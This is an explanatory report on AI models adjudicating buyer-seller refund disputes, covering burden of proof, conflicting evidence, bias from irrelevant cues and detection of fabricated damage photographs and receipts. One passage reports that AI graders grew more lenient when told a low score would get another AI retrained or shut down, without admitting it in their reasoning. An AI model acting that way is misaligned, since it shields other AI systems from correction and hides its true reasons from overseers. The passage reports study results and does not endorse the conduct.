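To weigh the seller's photograph, compare how often it would exist in each case. Say that 60 percent of sellers who packed the controller would have such a picture, and so would 30 percent of those who didn't, since they could have taken the controller out again afterwards. The photograph then doubles the odds that the seller packed it. If the buyer's photograph is equally strong evidence the other way, it halves them. Starting from even odds:

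odds = 1 × (0.60 / 0.30) × (0.30 / 0.60) = 1

The chance that the seller packed the controller is still 50 percent. On the same evidence, the seller keeps the $150 if the buyer has to prove that the controller was missing, but the buyer gets a refund if the seller has to prove that it was there.

An independent record could remove the need for this rule. Suppose the courier weighed the parcel at collection, and the weight fits a console with a controller. If the courier would record such a weight 95 percent of the time with the controller inside and 5 percent of the time without it, the odds that the controller was inside rise to 19 to 1. The seller would then win regardless of who had the burden, provided the rules only require a fact to be more likely than not. Some rules require more, so a buyer who is 80 percent likely to be right can still lose on a marketplace that demands "conclusive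 evidence".

Courts need a burden of proof because they can't leave a case undecided. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that each party usually has to prove its own claims, with exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers. An adjudicator therefore has to decide first whether a fact has been proved, and then who loses if it hasn't. A model that guesses whether the controller was in the box skips the question of proof, and its guess replaces the marketplace's rule for who loses when proof is missing.

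### Why do models favour buyers in one study and the company in another?

Most single models on VerdictBench found for buyers more often than the juries did, but ChatGPT 5.5 found for fewer of Lemon's customers than the human jurors did. In the domain-name disputes in DRAssist, a trademark owner tries to take a web address from the person who registered it. The trademark owners won two-thirds of the 351 cases, but the models favoured them even more. Mistral-7B named the trademark owner as the stronger party in all but two disputes. In the best set-up, Llama-3-8B agreed with the outcome in only 31 percent of the cases that registrants won. Its overall accuracy implies that it agreed in about 92 percent of the cases that trademark owners won.

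| | VerdictBench | Lemon | Domain names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules given to the model | None for single models | The human jurors' rules | Any rules cited in the case |
| Evidence | Messages, photographs and videos from both sides | Documents, with many of the key records held by the company | A summary made from the written decision |
| Who loses if nothing is proved | Usually the buyer, but the prompt didn't say so | The customer, as Claude Opus 4.8 applied the rules | The trademark owner |
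| Lean compared with human verdicts | Buyers, for most models | The company, for ChatGPT 5.5 | Trademark owners |

Most of the lean on VerdictBench remained when Sun and colleagues gave a small model the marketplace's rules, so missing rules can't explain all of it. The models also favoured trademark owners even though domain-name rules require the owner to prove the case, so a strict default can't be the full explanation either.

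The kind of evidence may matter too. A buyer can film a vacuum cleaner that won't charge, but it's hard for a Lemon customer to prove they didn't make a payment. If a model requires evidence from whoever complains, it will side with the buyer more often than with the Lemon customer. This explanation is plausible but untested.

The default outcome may drive the difference. The best evidence is that two versions of Claude found nearly the same facts in the Lemon disputes but applied different burdens of proof. Testing this properly would require running the same disputes twice, telling the model once that the customer must prove the claim and once that the company must disprove it. If the default outcome is the cause, only the verdicts in cases with balanced evidence should change.

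### Do models notice that the evidence conflicts?

Xu tested models on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that annotators had sorted by what the evidence showed. The test included 150 claims marked as conflicting and 35 marked as having too little evidence. Each model received the annotators' evidence, so it couldn't miss one side through a bad search. In one prompt, Xu explained when to answer "conflicting", told the models not to treat mixed evidence as pointing only one way, and gave three worked examples. Xu also tried a neutral prompt that only listed the possible answers and briefly explained each one.

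| Model | Picked a side on conflicting evidence | Same claims, neutral prompt | Picked a side on too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 20% |

The difference between the prompts matters for anyone designing a dispute system, because a model may rarely choose "unclear" if a marketplace adds it to the list of verdicts and says little else.

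Two of the four models often seemed to detect that the evidence was mixed. Xu asked each model separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, without asking for a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. With each yes, the model quoted evidence from both directions. The question didn't work reliably on the other two models, so it's unclear whether they had detected the conflicts.

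Making the models list the evidence for and against before deciding helped somewhat. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 18 percent of the conflicting claims, down from 29 percent, but it also called one-sided evidence conflicting in 20 percent of cases, up from 9 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b improved by 8 and 9 points, and Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

Asking a model how confident it is would catch few of these errors. In a test of an older panel of three models, the panel's average confidence was 90 percent when it wrongly picked a side and 93 percent when it was right to pick one. For example, it rejected the claim that face masks cause low oxygen with an average confidence of 96 percent. The evidence contradicted that claim for healthy people but raised a concern about lung patients who wear N95 masks for a long time.

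Individual votes were more informative. In 13 of the 27 errors with complete votes, one of the panel's three models had declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it. Letting a single "conflicting" vote decide the panel's answer cut the error rate from 19 to 10 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78 to 67 percent.

There are several reasons not to apply these rates directly to disputes. The labels are uncertain. Two people who reviewed 20 of the claims agreed on only ten, and they never both considered the same claim conflicting. Xu also turned off or minimised the models' reasoning, which may have made them worse at the task. Finally, an adjudicator eventually has to pick a side, so picking one isn't in itself an error. It is an error to treat a disputed fact as proved when it isn't, but this changes the result only if the burden of proof would have favoured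 the other party. Testing for this error would require models to mark each disputed fact as proved, disproved or unproved before giving a verdict.

Models can also use background knowledge to judge public claims. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), researchers replaced the relevant evidence for 300 claims with evidence about other claims. The smaller of two models still reached a decision on 43 claims, 27 of them correctly, and the larger on 21, 17 of them correctly. The correct decisions probably came from background knowledge of the subject. A model has no such knowledge of whether a particular box contained a controller, but it might rely on how similar disputes usually end.

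Telling a model to be sceptical of a record can make it trust the record too little. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models could spot outdated documents using the texts and a record that was sometimes incomplete. When the record had gaps, the models missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. When warned about the gaps, or told that the record was less authoritative, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught most of those faults again, but their false alarms also returned. They seemed to switch from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two item by item. The test had only 24 pairs of documents. If models treat disputes the same way, a warning that tracking data is sometimes wrong could lead them to ignore the data even when it's right.

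### When the file lacks the deciding fact

Sometimes an adjudicator can obtain the missing evidence. Du and colleagues built a system on this idea for sellers appealing against a marketplace's restrictions. A first reviewer screens each appeal, and a second re-examines those the first rejects.

The second reviewer often makes extra checks, and the first reviewer's file doesn't include the results. A model given only that file can easily write that the supplier's documents appear authentic when nobody has checked them.

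In one of their cases, a customer received food that had expired three months earlier. Amazon's warehouse had shipped it, so it wasn't clear whether the seller or the warehouse was at fault. The first decision went against the seller under a zero-tolerance policy. The seller then provided purchase orders and stock records, followed by an outside inspection of the warehouse. A reviewer eventually contacted the supplier directly. The seller won after 107 days. Although the food had expired, the checks suggested an isolated failure, with one defect in 4,523 transactions.

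The system stores each past case as a graph with four layers: evidence, checks, findings and a decision. For example, an invoice is evidence, comparing it with a supplier register is a check, and "supplier relationship confirmed" is a finding that supports reinstating the seller. If the second reviewer disagreed with the first, the graph links the first reviewer's finding to the one that overrode it.

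For a new appeal, the system works through these steps:

1. It maps the first reviewer's reasons for rejecting the appeal.
2. It retrieves 20 similar past cases and narrows them to five.
3. It finds the checks that resolved the same objections in those cases and adapts them to the new seller.
4. It searches the file for evidence that completes each check, and marks the check as verified or missing.
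5. It approves or rejects the appeal, or asks for more information if a critical check is missing.

A request names what is needed, such as the original invoice from a particular supplier. The checks come from reviewers' own records, which makes it harder for the model to invent a check. The system also abstains because a specific check is missing rather than because the model reports low confidence, which is an advantage because confidence was not very informative in Xu's test.

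All the versions that used a language model ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They agreed with the second reviewer as follows:

| Version | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Majority outcome of similar cases, no language model | 37.0% |
| Model with similar cases as plain text | 63.0% |
| Same, with requests for information | 66.7% |
| Model alone | 70.8% |
| Model alone, with requests for information | 87.5% |
| Full system with graphs | 95.8% |

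The paper describes only 27 test appeals. The first three percentages correspond to 10, 17 and 18 matches out of 27, but the other three fit 17, 21 and 23 out of 24. If those are the real counts, the full system matched on two more appeals than the simpler version, and adding similar cases as plain text didn't reduce the number of matches. The second reviewer approved 19 of the 27 appeals, so a program that approved everything would have scored 70 percent, about the same as the model alone.

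The scoring also favours versions that can ask for information. A request counts as correct if the deciding check relied on tools outside the file, even if the human then approved or rejected the appeal. This is fair for a system that hands such cases to a person, but the plain model could not earn the same credit.

The system began handling live appeals on 17 January 2026. It matched the second reviewer in 132 of the first 136 cases, or 97.1 percent, although the paper's abstract gives 96.3 percent. The detailed results imply that it wrongly rejected one seller and asked for information in three cases that the reviewer rejected. All 47 of its approvals were correct, but with so few approvals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Nobody ran the plain model on the same live cases, so the result doesn't show how much the graphs contributed.

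The same approach could help buyers and sellers when the missing evidence exists. A dispute system could ask for the courier's weight record or look up the buyer's other claims. But if the buyer opened the box alone, asking for more evidence may not establish what was in it. The dispute system would need a rule for when to stop asking and apply the burden of proof, and the appeals system doesn't provide one.

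### Does it help to weigh each argument first?

Pawar and colleagues tested a simpler method on the domain-name disputes and 104 Indian motor insurance disputes. In one version, a model named the stronger party and decided which of each side's demands to accept. In another, it first rated every argument as strong or weak. The prompt defined a strong argument as one supported by verifiable facts and credible evidence, and by an earlier case, a law or a policy term.

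Rating the arguments first helped overall in the insurance disputes, but not for every model. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 45 to 77 percent and Llama-3-8B's from 69 to 74 percent, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 78 to 70 percent. The accuracy of a majority vote of the three rose from 70 to 80 percent. Always choosing the insured person would have scored 66 percent. In the domain-name disputes, the gains were between zero and four points, and the best score was 73 percent, compared with 67 percent for always choosing the trademark owner.

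Mistral gained the most, but it had been doing worse than a coin toss, so the extra step may have done more to fix a prompt it handled badly than to improve its legal judgment. All three models are small and now old, and nobody has repeated the test with current ones.

The case files are another weakness. Models summarised complete decisions and left out the outcomes, but a summary's description of an argument could still hint at who won. One summary listed the driver's valid licence among the insurer's arguments, although it helped the other side, and this contributed to a wrong verdict. Models also determined the winner of each insurance dispute, and GPT-4o-mini produced the reference ratings for individual arguments.

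Rating arguments doesn't remove the need for a burden of proof, as one disagreement between the models shows. Both sides agreed that floodwater had submerged a vehicle, but the insurer argued the owner hadn't taken proper precautions. GPT-4o-mini rated this argument weak because the insurer had no specific evidence of carelessness. Mistral rated it strong because precautions could have prevented the damage, and its verdict for the insurer matched the real one. Pawar and colleagues consider Mistral's reasoning clearly better. But a flood can also submerge a careful owner's vehicle, so the lack of evidence was a reasonable objection unless the policy required the owner to prove they had taken precautions.

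### Cues that shouldn't count

Researchers can test whether an irrelevant detail affects a model's verdicts by changing that detail and keeping the evidence the same. None of the experiments below used disputes between buyers and sellers, but the cues they tested could easily appear in such disputes.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models choose between two summaries with nearly the same content. They padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) had six older models compare pairs of factual answers and pairs of stories. They attached made-up labels about who wrote each answer or story, then swapped the labels.

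*LLM Safety in Judicial AI* asked five models how much employers owed workers in cases drawn from 10,000 Chinese labour judgments. It then gave the models figures measuring negative sentiment in social media comments about labour issues. *Context Over Content* had three models grade the same 1,520 AI responses with and without a sentence about the consequences of the scores, such as that the graded AI would be retrained or shut down if it scored low.

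| Cue | Size of the effect | Did the stated reasons admit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 4–11 points towards the longer text | Not measured directly |
| Confident tone | 4–11 points towards the confident text | Not measured directly |
| "Human" or "AI" label | 6–21 points towards "human" on factual answers, 7–45 on stories | In at most 2% of cases |
| "Educated" or "uneducated" label | 14–51 points towards "educated" on factual answers, 8–74 on stories | In 2.5–76% on factual answers, 1.5–13% on stories |
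| Public sentiment | Average award rose from 1.4–2.3 to 1.5–3.9 times the court's, depending on the model | Not tested |
| Stated consequences | Up to 9.8 points more lenient | Never, in the models whose reasoning was available |

Tapwal and colleagues found that between 30 and 67 percent of explanations echoed the length or tone cue, for instance by praising a padded summary as detailed. Such an explanation is closer to a justification than an admission that the cue influenced the model, because a reader would think the model had found a real advantage.

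A model may follow a cue whether or not its explanation mentions it. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76 percent of its explanations of factual answers, and its choices still shifted by 51 points. GPT-4o preferred answers labelled as an expert's over those from an unknown source by 18 points and never mentioned the label. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. A marketplace therefore can't rule out an irrelevant influence by reading a model's reasons. It has to change the cue and check whether the verdict changes.

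The model also has to decide which cues are irrelevant. A seller's long history on the site resembles an "expert" label, but account history can be evidence, as it was when an eBay arbitrator found that one buyer had made eight similar claims.

The public sentiment result is the least certain. Xie and colleagues write that the sentiment figures replaced the original case context in the prompt, so some of the change may come from missing facts. The averages also overstate the typical error, because an award can be many times too high but never more than 100 percent too low.

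Gupta and colleagues described consequences for an AI system, and the effect may not be the same when the consequences fall on a person, such as a seller who writes that losing the dispute would ruin a small business. In legal experiments, Posner and Saran found that models mostly ignored sympathy. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models act as jurors and found that a statement from the defendant left about 70 to 80 percent of decisions unchanged. In one example, the statement backfired, and the model's reasons mentioned it. A GPT-4o-mini juror that would otherwise have acquitted the defendant wrote that the defendant's privilege and manner made the expressed regret less sympathetic.

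Tapwal and colleagues also tested two defences. Telling the models to judge accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made the problem worse, with shifts of 8 to 14 points, perhaps because a confident text sounds more fluent. The second defence had the models write notes with quotations from the texts, lock those notes, and base their scores only on them. This reduced the shifts to between zero and two points. However, when the labels were hidden, models using locked notes called 82 to 94 percent of the near-identical pairs a tie, while models that chose directly almost never did. An adjudicator can't declare a tie between a buyer and a seller, so locked notes might protect a dispute verdict less well.

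## Can models recognise a fabricated photograph of damage?

General-purpose models usually miss fabricated photographs of damage, but they rarely reject real ones. In the most direct test, *FraudBench* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eleven multimodal models flagged an average of 20 percent of photographs with fake damage and accepted 95 percent of photographs with real damage. Some detectors trained to spot generated images did much better, although the best one missed most fakes from one of the six image generators.

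### Why added damage is hard to spot

Suppose a buyer receives an undamaged kettle, photographs it on the kitchen counter and uses an image editor to add a crack near the spout. Apart from the crack, the picture is a real photograph of the right kettle in the buyer's own kitchen, so it will match the listing and any other photographs the buyer sends.

A picture generated entirely from a written description can contain more errors, because the software has to invent the kettle, the logo and the room. The scene may also not make sense. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, describe a generated picture of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. One participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models tested classified it as real. Such clues are mostly missing when a fake starts from a photograph of a real scene.

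Editing software can add damage to a photograph in two ways, which *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treats separately. Some programs change only a selected area. Others, often including chat assistants, redraw the whole picture and keep it much the same apart from the added damage. A redrawn picture can look just as genuine to a person, but it may contain faint traces of the software throughout, which gives an automatic detector more to find.

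A model judging a dispute may never look for those traces. If it is instructed to check whether the item is damaged, it can answer yes for the edited kettle because the picture shows a crack. It doesn't have to consider how the crack got there, and being better at seeing cracks will only make it more certain of its answer. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly perfect at detecting damage in JD.com's genuine photographs, but it flagged only 37 percent of the fakes in FraudBench, where its task was to find fakes. A model instructed only to look for damage would probably flag fewer.

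### How FraudBench works

Yan and colleagues started with 822 real reviews that included photographs. Of these, 590 came from Amazon and covered 27 types of product. The rest came from Trip.com, where customers review hotels, attractions and transport; the food delivery service GrabFood; and photographs the researchers took themselves. A multimodal model and human annotators sorted the pictures into 1,012 that showed real damage and 988 that didn't.

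The researchers then wrote a prompt for each undamaged picture and had six image models add damage to it, which produced 5,928 fakes. People checked the quality of the fakes. The test excluded the undamaged originals, so the task was always to distinguish fake damage from real damage.

*FraudBench* reports its main results for one picture at a time, without the review text. Its table below gives the percentage of each generator's fakes that each model flagged, and the average across the six generators. The last column is the false alarm rate on real damage.

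| | GPT Image 2 | Grok Imagine | Nano Banana 2 | Wan 2.7 | Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen-Image-Edit | Average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | 19.9 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 49.1 | 69.2 | 36.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 14.4 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 | 40.7 | 53.1 | 32.5 | 11.8 |
| QVQ-Max | 22.0 | 23.9 | 29.4 | 32.1 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 29.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 7.7 | 14.0 | 17.9 | 26.6 | 32.5 | 44.1 | 23.8 | 2.3 |
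| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 4.3 | 9.0 | 17.2 | 24.7 | 27.8 | 36.4 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 18.8 | 21.8 | 26.2 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 35.6 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 16.1 | 24.2 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.0 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 12.9 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 12.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.8 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 20.2 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
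| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| People | 42.0 | 50.9 | 53.9 | 59.8 | 69.7 | 70.9 | 57.9 | 20.7 |

Models caught more than half of the fakes in only two of the 66 combinations of model and generator, both with images from Qwen-Image-Edit. Yan and colleagues compare the models with the 50 percent that random guessing would catch, which is a little unfair because guessing would also flag half of the honest buyers. Gemini 3 Flash clearly did better than guessing, since it flagged fakes about 20 times as often as real damage. QVQ-Max flagged the two at almost the same rate, which is close to what guessing would produce.

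Models caught roughly 25 to 30 percent of fake cracks, leaks and shattered items, but only 12 to 14 percent of fake bends and packaging damage. A dented box may be easier to fake because it has fewer sharp details to get right.

People caught more fakes than any of the models, but they also rejected one in five photographs of real damage. People sometimes notice physically implausible details. In *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, one participant became suspicious of a photograph of cracked eggs because the edges of the cracks were too regular.

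Seeing more of the claim seemed to help models tell fabricated photographs from real ones. The average of Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate and the share of real photographs it accepted rose from 67.4 percent with one picture to 72.0 percent with one picture and the review, and to 82.3 percent with several pictures and the review. With several pictures, a model can check whether a crack has the same shape and position in each.

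Some of that gain may come from flaws in the dataset, though. In *Evi-VN*, Tao, Wu and Jiang (2026) trained their own classifiers on FraudBench. A classifier that used only the text was right 92 percent of the time, because the generated reviews attached to the fakes were easy to tell from real complaints. Another, which used only the number of claims that shared a user, an item or a location, was right 83 percent of the time. A classifier that used only image features was right 76 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for always answering "fake". The complete system was right 97.8 percent of the time, but it also used the text and those links, so its score is little evidence of whether software can recognise fabricated damage from a photograph alone.

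### Are the models blind or just cautious?

A model can miss fakes because it can't tell them from real photographs, or because its threshold for calling a picture fake is high. The bell-curve assumption used earlier for buyer and seller wins gives a rough way to separate these two causes. On that assumption, Gemini 3 Flash's scores for real and fake damage are about 1.8 standard deviations apart, compared with about 1.0 for people. If Gemini 3 Flash wrongly called real damage fake as often as people did, it would catch about 83 percent of the fakes.

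That figure is a large extrapolation from the roughly 18 real photographs that the model flagged, but Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with pictures generated entirely by AI. They collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, such as spoiled food and damaged cars, and had six image generators each make a counterpart to every photograph. The 136 human participants judged 20 pictures each, and four models judged all 1,400.

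None of the models flagged a real photograph as fake. They caught 44 percent of the fakes on average, but only 5.9 percent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose fakes were hardest to detect. People caught 65 percent of the fakes but also flagged 36 percent of the real photographs. Tan and colleagues then combined each answer with its stated confidence to rank the pictures from most to least likely to be fake. Gemini 3 Flash ranked a random fake above a random real photograph 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for people. GPT-5.1 also beat people, at 75 percent, although it had flagged only 32 percent of the fakes.

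A marketplace could ask for a confidence score and choose its own threshold. But the models gave nearly all their answers a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7, which leaves little room to set a threshold. Tan and colleagues also report that higher confidence went with lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65 percent of the time at level 5 and 29 percent at level 7. This is partly because six out of seven pictures in the test were fake, so a model that confidently calls most pictures real will usually be wrong. The same confident answer would usually be right for ordinary claims, but mainly because fakes are rare among them.

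The models' explanations don't help much either. In 96 percent of the cases where GPT-5.1 called a picture real, it gave a stock reason, such as natural textures or no visible signs of AI, instead of pointing to a particular detail. As on other tasks, the models share many errors. All four missed the same 39 percent of fakes, compared with about 10 percent if their errors had been independent. People's mistakes overlapped much less with the models', so a person and a model together should catch more fakes than two models.

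Changing the prompt may not make a model more likely to call something fake. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested newer models on fake videos with three kinds of prompt. GPT-5.5 flagged between 2.9 and 4.4 percent of the fakes, whichever prompt was used. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged more than half, but judging by its overall score, it also rejected about a quarter of the real clips. *Beyond Generation* (2026) found in October that some models were clearly able to spot fake pictures of faces, while others did about as well as chance.

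Unlike those two studies, FraudBench used photographs of damage, but the OpenAI and Google models it tested were the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Nobody has published FraudBench results for the larger models or their successors. Those might do considerably better, though they would also have to detect fakes made with newer image editors.

### Detectors trained to spot generated images

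Specialised detectors learn from labelled examples of real and generated pictures, and return a score instead of an explanation. FraudBench includes four of them, each in two versions trained on different collections of pictures, which are named in brackets.

| | GPT Image 2 | Grok Imagine | Nano Banana 2 | Wan 2.7 | Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen-Image-Edit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
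| ForgeLens (GenImage) | 96.7 | 15.8 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.9 | 4.3 |
| ForgeLens (ProGAN) | 70.0 | 21.7 | 51.6 | 82.3 | 85.9 | 92.5 | 4.2 |
| Effort (SD-v1.4) | 71.0 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 14.7 |
| Effort (Chameleon) | 82.8 | 82.4 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 94.9 |
| CO-SPY (ProGAN) | 97.7 | 9.9 | 31.2 | 21.8 | 89.4 | 99.6 | 1.8 |
| CO-SPY (SD-v1.4) | 36.0 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 36.0 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
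| IAPL (ProGAN) | 25.5 | 29.5 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 39.8 | 56.8 | 4.0 |
| IAPL (SD-v1.4) | 97.3 | 89.5 | 91.6 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 99.4 | 50.1 |

The best version of ForgeLens caught nearly all the fakes from five of the generators, including GPT Image 2, whose fakes were the hardest for both people and multimodal models to detect. It must be using traces that people can't see. But it caught only 16 percent of the fakes from Grok Imagine. Its average detection rate of 85 percent would therefore be a poor guide to the protection it offers, because refund fraudsters can choose their generator and tell others which one works.

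Effort's results depended heavily on the pictures used to train it. One version flagged 15 percent of the photographs of real damage as fake, and the other flagged 95 percent, a higher rate than for the actual fakes. A marketplace therefore can't rely on a detector's name or its score on someone else's pictures. Tan and colleagues tried three other detectors on their wholly generated images, and these detectors caught 0, 1 and 9 percent of the images.

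### Finding the edited spot

A score for how likely a photograph is to be fake gives an adjudicator little to check. If the model also flags a specific detail as fake, such as a crack near a spout, someone can look for the crack in the buyer's other photographs, and the buyer can respond.

In *FragFake*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can name what an image editor has changed. They took 1,600 ordinary photographs and had GPT-4o write instructions to add or replace an object. Four image editors carried these out, producing 20,222 edited pictures. In the harder version of the test, no two instructions used the same new object, so a model couldn't succeed by learning to associate particular objects, such as potted plants, with editing.

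Without extra training, GPT-4o did best on edits by Google's Gemini. In the harder version, it correctly classified 81 percent of pictures as edited or unedited, but named the changed object in 45 percent of the edited ones. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, classified 54 percent correctly and named 5 percent of the changed objects. After training on 3,000 examples, it classified 99 percent correctly and named 69 percent of the objects.

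So in many pictures the trained model detected an edit without locating it. It may have relied on traces spread across the whole image. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that most detectors of edited images depend more on such traces than on the added content.

A model that relies on the traces left by one editing program may fail when the images were edited with another. After training on edits made by MagicBrush, Qwen2.5-VL named 82 percent of the changes made by UltraEdit, 13 percent of those made by Gemini and none of those made by a fourth editor, GoT. Training on Gemini's edits carried over better, and the model then named between 47 and 69 percent of the changes made by each of the other three editors.

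These tests are only loosely related to refund claims, because adding a plant to a living room changes much more of the picture than adding a scratch to a phone. Each test set also had only 100 edited pictures, and the editing tools are older than those in FraudBench.

Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, tried to make a model look for the edit itself. They trained Qwen2.5-VL by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and learns from those that earn the highest reward. For an edited picture, the model has to draw a box around the change, and its reward is

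overlap = area shared by the two boxes / total area covered by either box

If the model's box contains the whole crack and an equal area of undamaged kettle, the reward is 0.5. If the model correctly answers "edited" but puts the box in the wrong place, it gets no reward for accuracy. The trained model detected edits more accurately than the four earlier methods it was compared with on all four test sets, and ranked first or second at outlining them. None of those sets consists of damage claims, but FraudBench could be used for the same training, since a researcher who adds the damage can record where it is.

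Small edits will probably remain the hardest to detect. Pandolfini and colleagues took detectors trained on wholly generated pictures and tested them on more than 300,000 edited ones. They conclude that the detectors work reliably when the edit covers a medium or large area, or when the software redraws the whole picture. But a fake scratch may cover less than 1 percent of a photograph. A crack 100 pixels long in a 4,000-pixel photograph would be only 11 pixels long if the picture were shrunk to 448 pixels, as in PhoneQC.

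### What compression and missing metadata do

Buyers rarely send the original file. A phone, a messaging app or the marketplace usually saves the photograph as a JPEG, which makes the file smaller by discarding fine detail. Many detectors use that detail to find traces of an image generator. *FAIR* (2026) describes how compression destroys it and, at low quality, adds a pattern of small square blocks.

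*Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that one trace of generation survived JPEG compression at a quality setting of 60 out of 100, though it was weaker. Pandolfini and colleagues trained detectors on repeatedly compressed pictures, and these still worked well at that setting. However, this result is for pictures that the software had completely redrawn, so it may not hold for a small edit in an otherwise untouched photograph.

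Compression can also make a test misleading. If the real photographs in a dataset have passed through a shopping site and the fakes come straight from a generator, a detector can tell them apart by how the files were saved. Tao and colleagues excluded image dimensions, file size and the amount of camera data from their classifier for a similar reason. Yan and colleagues' detectors worked from the pictures themselves, but could still have picked up differences in compression. Repeating the test after resaving every picture at the same size and quality would show how much this matters.

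Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as the time, the camera and sometimes the location. Some generators add a signed record of the image's origin, under the C2PA standard, or a hidden watermark in the pixels. A generator's record or watermark is strong evidence that software made or changed the picture, but many generators add neither, so their absence is very weak evidence that a photograph is genuine. Missing camera data is weak evidence of fabrication, because screenshots and many apps remove it from genuine photographs.

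### What the rates mean for 1,000 claims

Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 claims, each with one photograph, and 30 of the photographs are fabricated. A detector that catches 60 percent of fabricated photographs and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones would catch 18 fakes (30 × 0.60), miss 12, and flag about 48 honest claims (970 × 0.05). The table repeats the calculation with FraudBench's measured rates, assuming that each of its six generators produced an equal share of the fakes.

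| | Fakes flagged, of 30 | Honest claims flagged, of 970 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 17 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4 | 6 | 39% |
| ForgeLens (GenImage) | 26 | 42 | 38% |
| IAPL (SD-v1.4) | 29 | 486 | 6% |
| People | 17 | 201 | 8% |

Even with the better systems, most flagged claims would come from honest buyers. If a marketplace refused every claim that Gemini 3 Flash flagged, it would block 11 fraudulent refunds and 17 legitimate ones. A flag justifies a closer look but is far too weak to decide a case alone.

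The lack of a flag is even weaker evidence. Before any check, 3 percent of the photographs are fake. Among those that Gemini 3 Flash doesn't flag, 2 percent are fake (about 19 of 972). An adjudicator who treats an unflagged photograph as verified is therefore relying on a check that barely changes the probability that it is real.

A claim with several photographs is more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a model wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine pictures, an honest buyer who sends five would have a 23 percent chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95⁵), assuming the errors are independent. Errors on pictures taken with the same phone in the same room are probably related, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5 percent.

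Assuming that the fakes come equally from six generators also makes the detectors look better than they are. If all 30 came from Grok Imagine, ForgeLens would catch about five of them and still flag 42 honest buyers.

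## Can models recognise forged receipts, messages and records?

Some models can recognise most receipts that software has generated from scratch. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the best of five models flagged 97 percent of them, but also wrongly flagged 7 percent of real receipts. A single changed number on a genuine document is much harder to spot. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o did no better than chance at detecting such changes. There is very little evidence on forged messages, and seemingly none on forged delivery records.

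### How documents differ from photographs

An adjudicator can check whether the details on a receipt are consistent without deciding whether the image of the receipt looks real. The prices have to add up to the subtotal, the tax has to fit the rate, and the shop has to sell the goods listed. Similar checks may not expose a fabricated photograph of a cracked kettle, because it may not conflict with anything else in the file.

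The visual traces may be weaker in documents, though, because much of the page is blank. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, ran 545 photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes through the same image generators. All six detectors were worse at ranking fakes above real pictures for documents than for ordinary scenes, by an average of 7 percentage points. For most detectors, the useful traces were mostly around the text.

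A model could check whether a document looks real and whether its contents agree with one another. It could also compare the document with a record that neither party controls, such as the carrier's tracking data or the platform's own copy of the messages.

### Receipts generated from scratch

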